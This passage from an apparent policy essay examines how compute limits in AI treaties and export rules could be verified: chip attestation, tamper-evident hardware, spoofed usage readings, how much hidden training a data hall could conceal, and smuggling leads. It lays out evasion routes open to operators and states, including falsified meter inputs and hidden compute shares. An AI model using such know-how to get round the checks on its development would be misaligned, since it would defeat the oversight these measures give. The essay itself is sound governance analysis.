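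Whether this is a larger problem than false inputs depends on what the verifier wants to know. Gloria Z writes mainly about AI services that must run approved safety filters. The filter and the model's answers are inside the protected machine, so the verifier depends almost entirely on the hardware and the code. A usage check depends on readings that may pass through Halden's software before they reach the GPU. The GPU would sign a false reading from outside even if the Inspectorate had examined every transistor in the chip.

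There are good reasons to be optimistic about auditing. AI companies want to prove to customers that they cannot read private chats, which gives them a commercial reason to make their systems easier to check. Several projects publish designs for security chips, and some of this open hardware is already in products such as Chromebooks. But manufacturing remains opaque, and publishing the design of a GPU would be a much bigger step than publishing that of a small security chip. Gloria Z also concedes that a company gains little by making its product withstand a hostile state.

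### Evidence of tampering

Ansari argues that the right standard for hardware depends on who is attacking it, and sorts adversaries into three tiers:

- Commercial actors want to avoid fees or reporting rules. They mostly attack software, for example by altering poorly protected firmware or disguising their workloads.
- Well-funded groups outside government operate where the law leaves them alone. They can also attack selected chips physically.
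- States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but doing this to thousands of chips is implausible even for them. A greater danger is that a state plants a flaw during design or manufacture, which then reaches every chip in the production run.

For companies and non-state groups, Ansari would accept hardware that makes cheating more expensive than complying. For states, the proposed standard is tamper-evident assurance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A country may successfully attack its own chips, but the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, perhaps by cutting open a sample or noticing an inconsistency in the chip register.

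Engineers are much more likely to meet this standard than to build a chip that nobody can break. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly accepts that the operator may be able to defeat secure boot, the feature that restricts a chip to approved system software, provided that random inspections would reveal the damage.

However, the tiers may no longer reflect what companies can do. If attacks on server processors are as cheap as TEE.fail, a company can afford them too. A register of chip keys still helps, because a key taken from one processor cannot be used to attest for the others. Halden would have to attack each processor separately.

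Tamper-evident chips also do little about false inputs, because input spoofing leaves the chip intact. All three kinds of adversary can edit readings in software they control, so the tiers do little to distinguish who can spoof inputs. To apply the standard to inputs, the Inspectorate would need protected read paths and attested monitoring firmware, which, according to Kimpson and colleagues, do not yet exist. Until they do, the evidence of spoofing will mostly be contradictory records, such as a low activity reading and a high electricity bill.

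### One per cent of a data hall

A treaty may also have to detect very small discrepancies. Gloria Z imagines a data centre whose 10,000 GPUs all seem fully occupied with permitted work, while 1 per cent of their computing power goes to something else. If each GPU can perform 10^15 operations a second, the hidden work proceeds at

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations a second.

It reaches 10^24 operations after

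10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it would take 289 days.

The 10^24 limit comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model. The hidden 1 per cent would reach the lower limit in 12 days.

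The verifier can turn the calculation round to find how much unexplained computing it can tolerate. If L is the limit, N the number of GPUs, r the speed of each and t the length of time, the largest tolerable share is

s = L / (N × r × t).

A limit of 10^24 allows about 0.3 per cent of the computing that Halden's hall can do in a year. Another proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten list sets the limit at 10^25, which allows about 3 per cent. Two more set it at 10^27, which the entire hall would need over three years at full speed to reach.

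No published method comes close to 0.3 per cent. Even with a trusted meter and several favourable assumptions, the best power-based estimate left 5.9 per cent of capacity unexplained. Hidden work using that much capacity could reach 10^24 operations in about 20 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only computing that would use thousands of chips for several months, and warns that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise when methods rely on sampling. Halden's hidden 1 per cent equals 100 GPUs. A government that could obtain 100 unregistered GPUs could put them in the container without interfering with the monitored hall.

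Raising the limit would make verification much easier, but it would also allow more capable models. The limit would have to come down again as algorithms improved. Ansari notes that developers can already evade the limit by training a large model in private and using it to teach a smaller one.

### Smugglers, companies and rival states

Export enforcement can tolerate much less accurate checks. Suppose a dealer diverts 20 shipments of chips, and a location check has only a 20 per cent chance of producing a useful lead on each. If the chances are independent, at least one lead turns up with a probability of

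1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99 per cent.

A state that breaks a treaty may need only one secret training run. With the same 20 per cent chance of detection, that run has an 80 per cent chance of going undetected.

American policy already relies on leads. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling (California Insider, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*). The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers report possible diversions (Washington Examiner, *Pass the Chip Security Act*). A bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would also require notifications from companies with export licences. Faisal reports that NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. A smuggler can still remove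 a chip from the server that runs the software.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept a company's own certification that all chips are accounted for, but only if the Commerce Secretary determined that the company kept continuous and secure control of them. This condition is sensible because it tests the basis for the company's claim. Faisal describes another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, that targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Location checks cannot detect such use.

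Domestic regulators have more ways to follow up a suspicion, such as demanding invoices, questioning staff and imposing fines. Ansari rates TEE attestation of workloads as a strong fit for domestic rules but useful only with caveats in a treaty. Signed readings would improve on self-reported figures even if Halden could falsify them, because a signed record is hard to disown later. If the electricity bill contradicts it, the Inspectorate has a specific false statement to take to court.

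Treaty inspectors have no court of that kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they respond to an ambiguous finding in stages, first requesting clarification, then moving to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation.

The three claims therefore fare differently in each setting:

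| Claim | Domestic rules | Export control | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Reliable for registered chips that reply quickly, but seldom the main question | Reliable for the same chips; a missing or slow reply is a lead | Reliable only while keys and landmarks are secure; no evidence about hidden chips |
| Usage | Fairly good with a cloud company's records; weak with the owner's own readings | Weak evidence of who the customer is | Too imprecise for a limit of 10^24; more promising for much higher limits |
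| Training | Useful for checking code and known data; the origin of private data needs an ordinary audit | Little help in finding smuggled chips | Weak until both sides trust the hardware and can rule out undeclared runs |

Some sceptics think that the whole approach will fail. Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over networked computers in general. Ansari considers this the strongest version of the sceptics' case. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Ansari warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods keep improving. It is not yet clear whether the methods can keep up with the most advanced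 models.

Supporters can point to arms control, where inspectors have worked for decades with imperfect instruments and uncooperative hosts. Ansari quotes Mauricio Baker's view that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation may have to start soon. Governments can demand changes to AI chips because so few companies make them, but Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036, possibly before secure on-chip meters are widespread.
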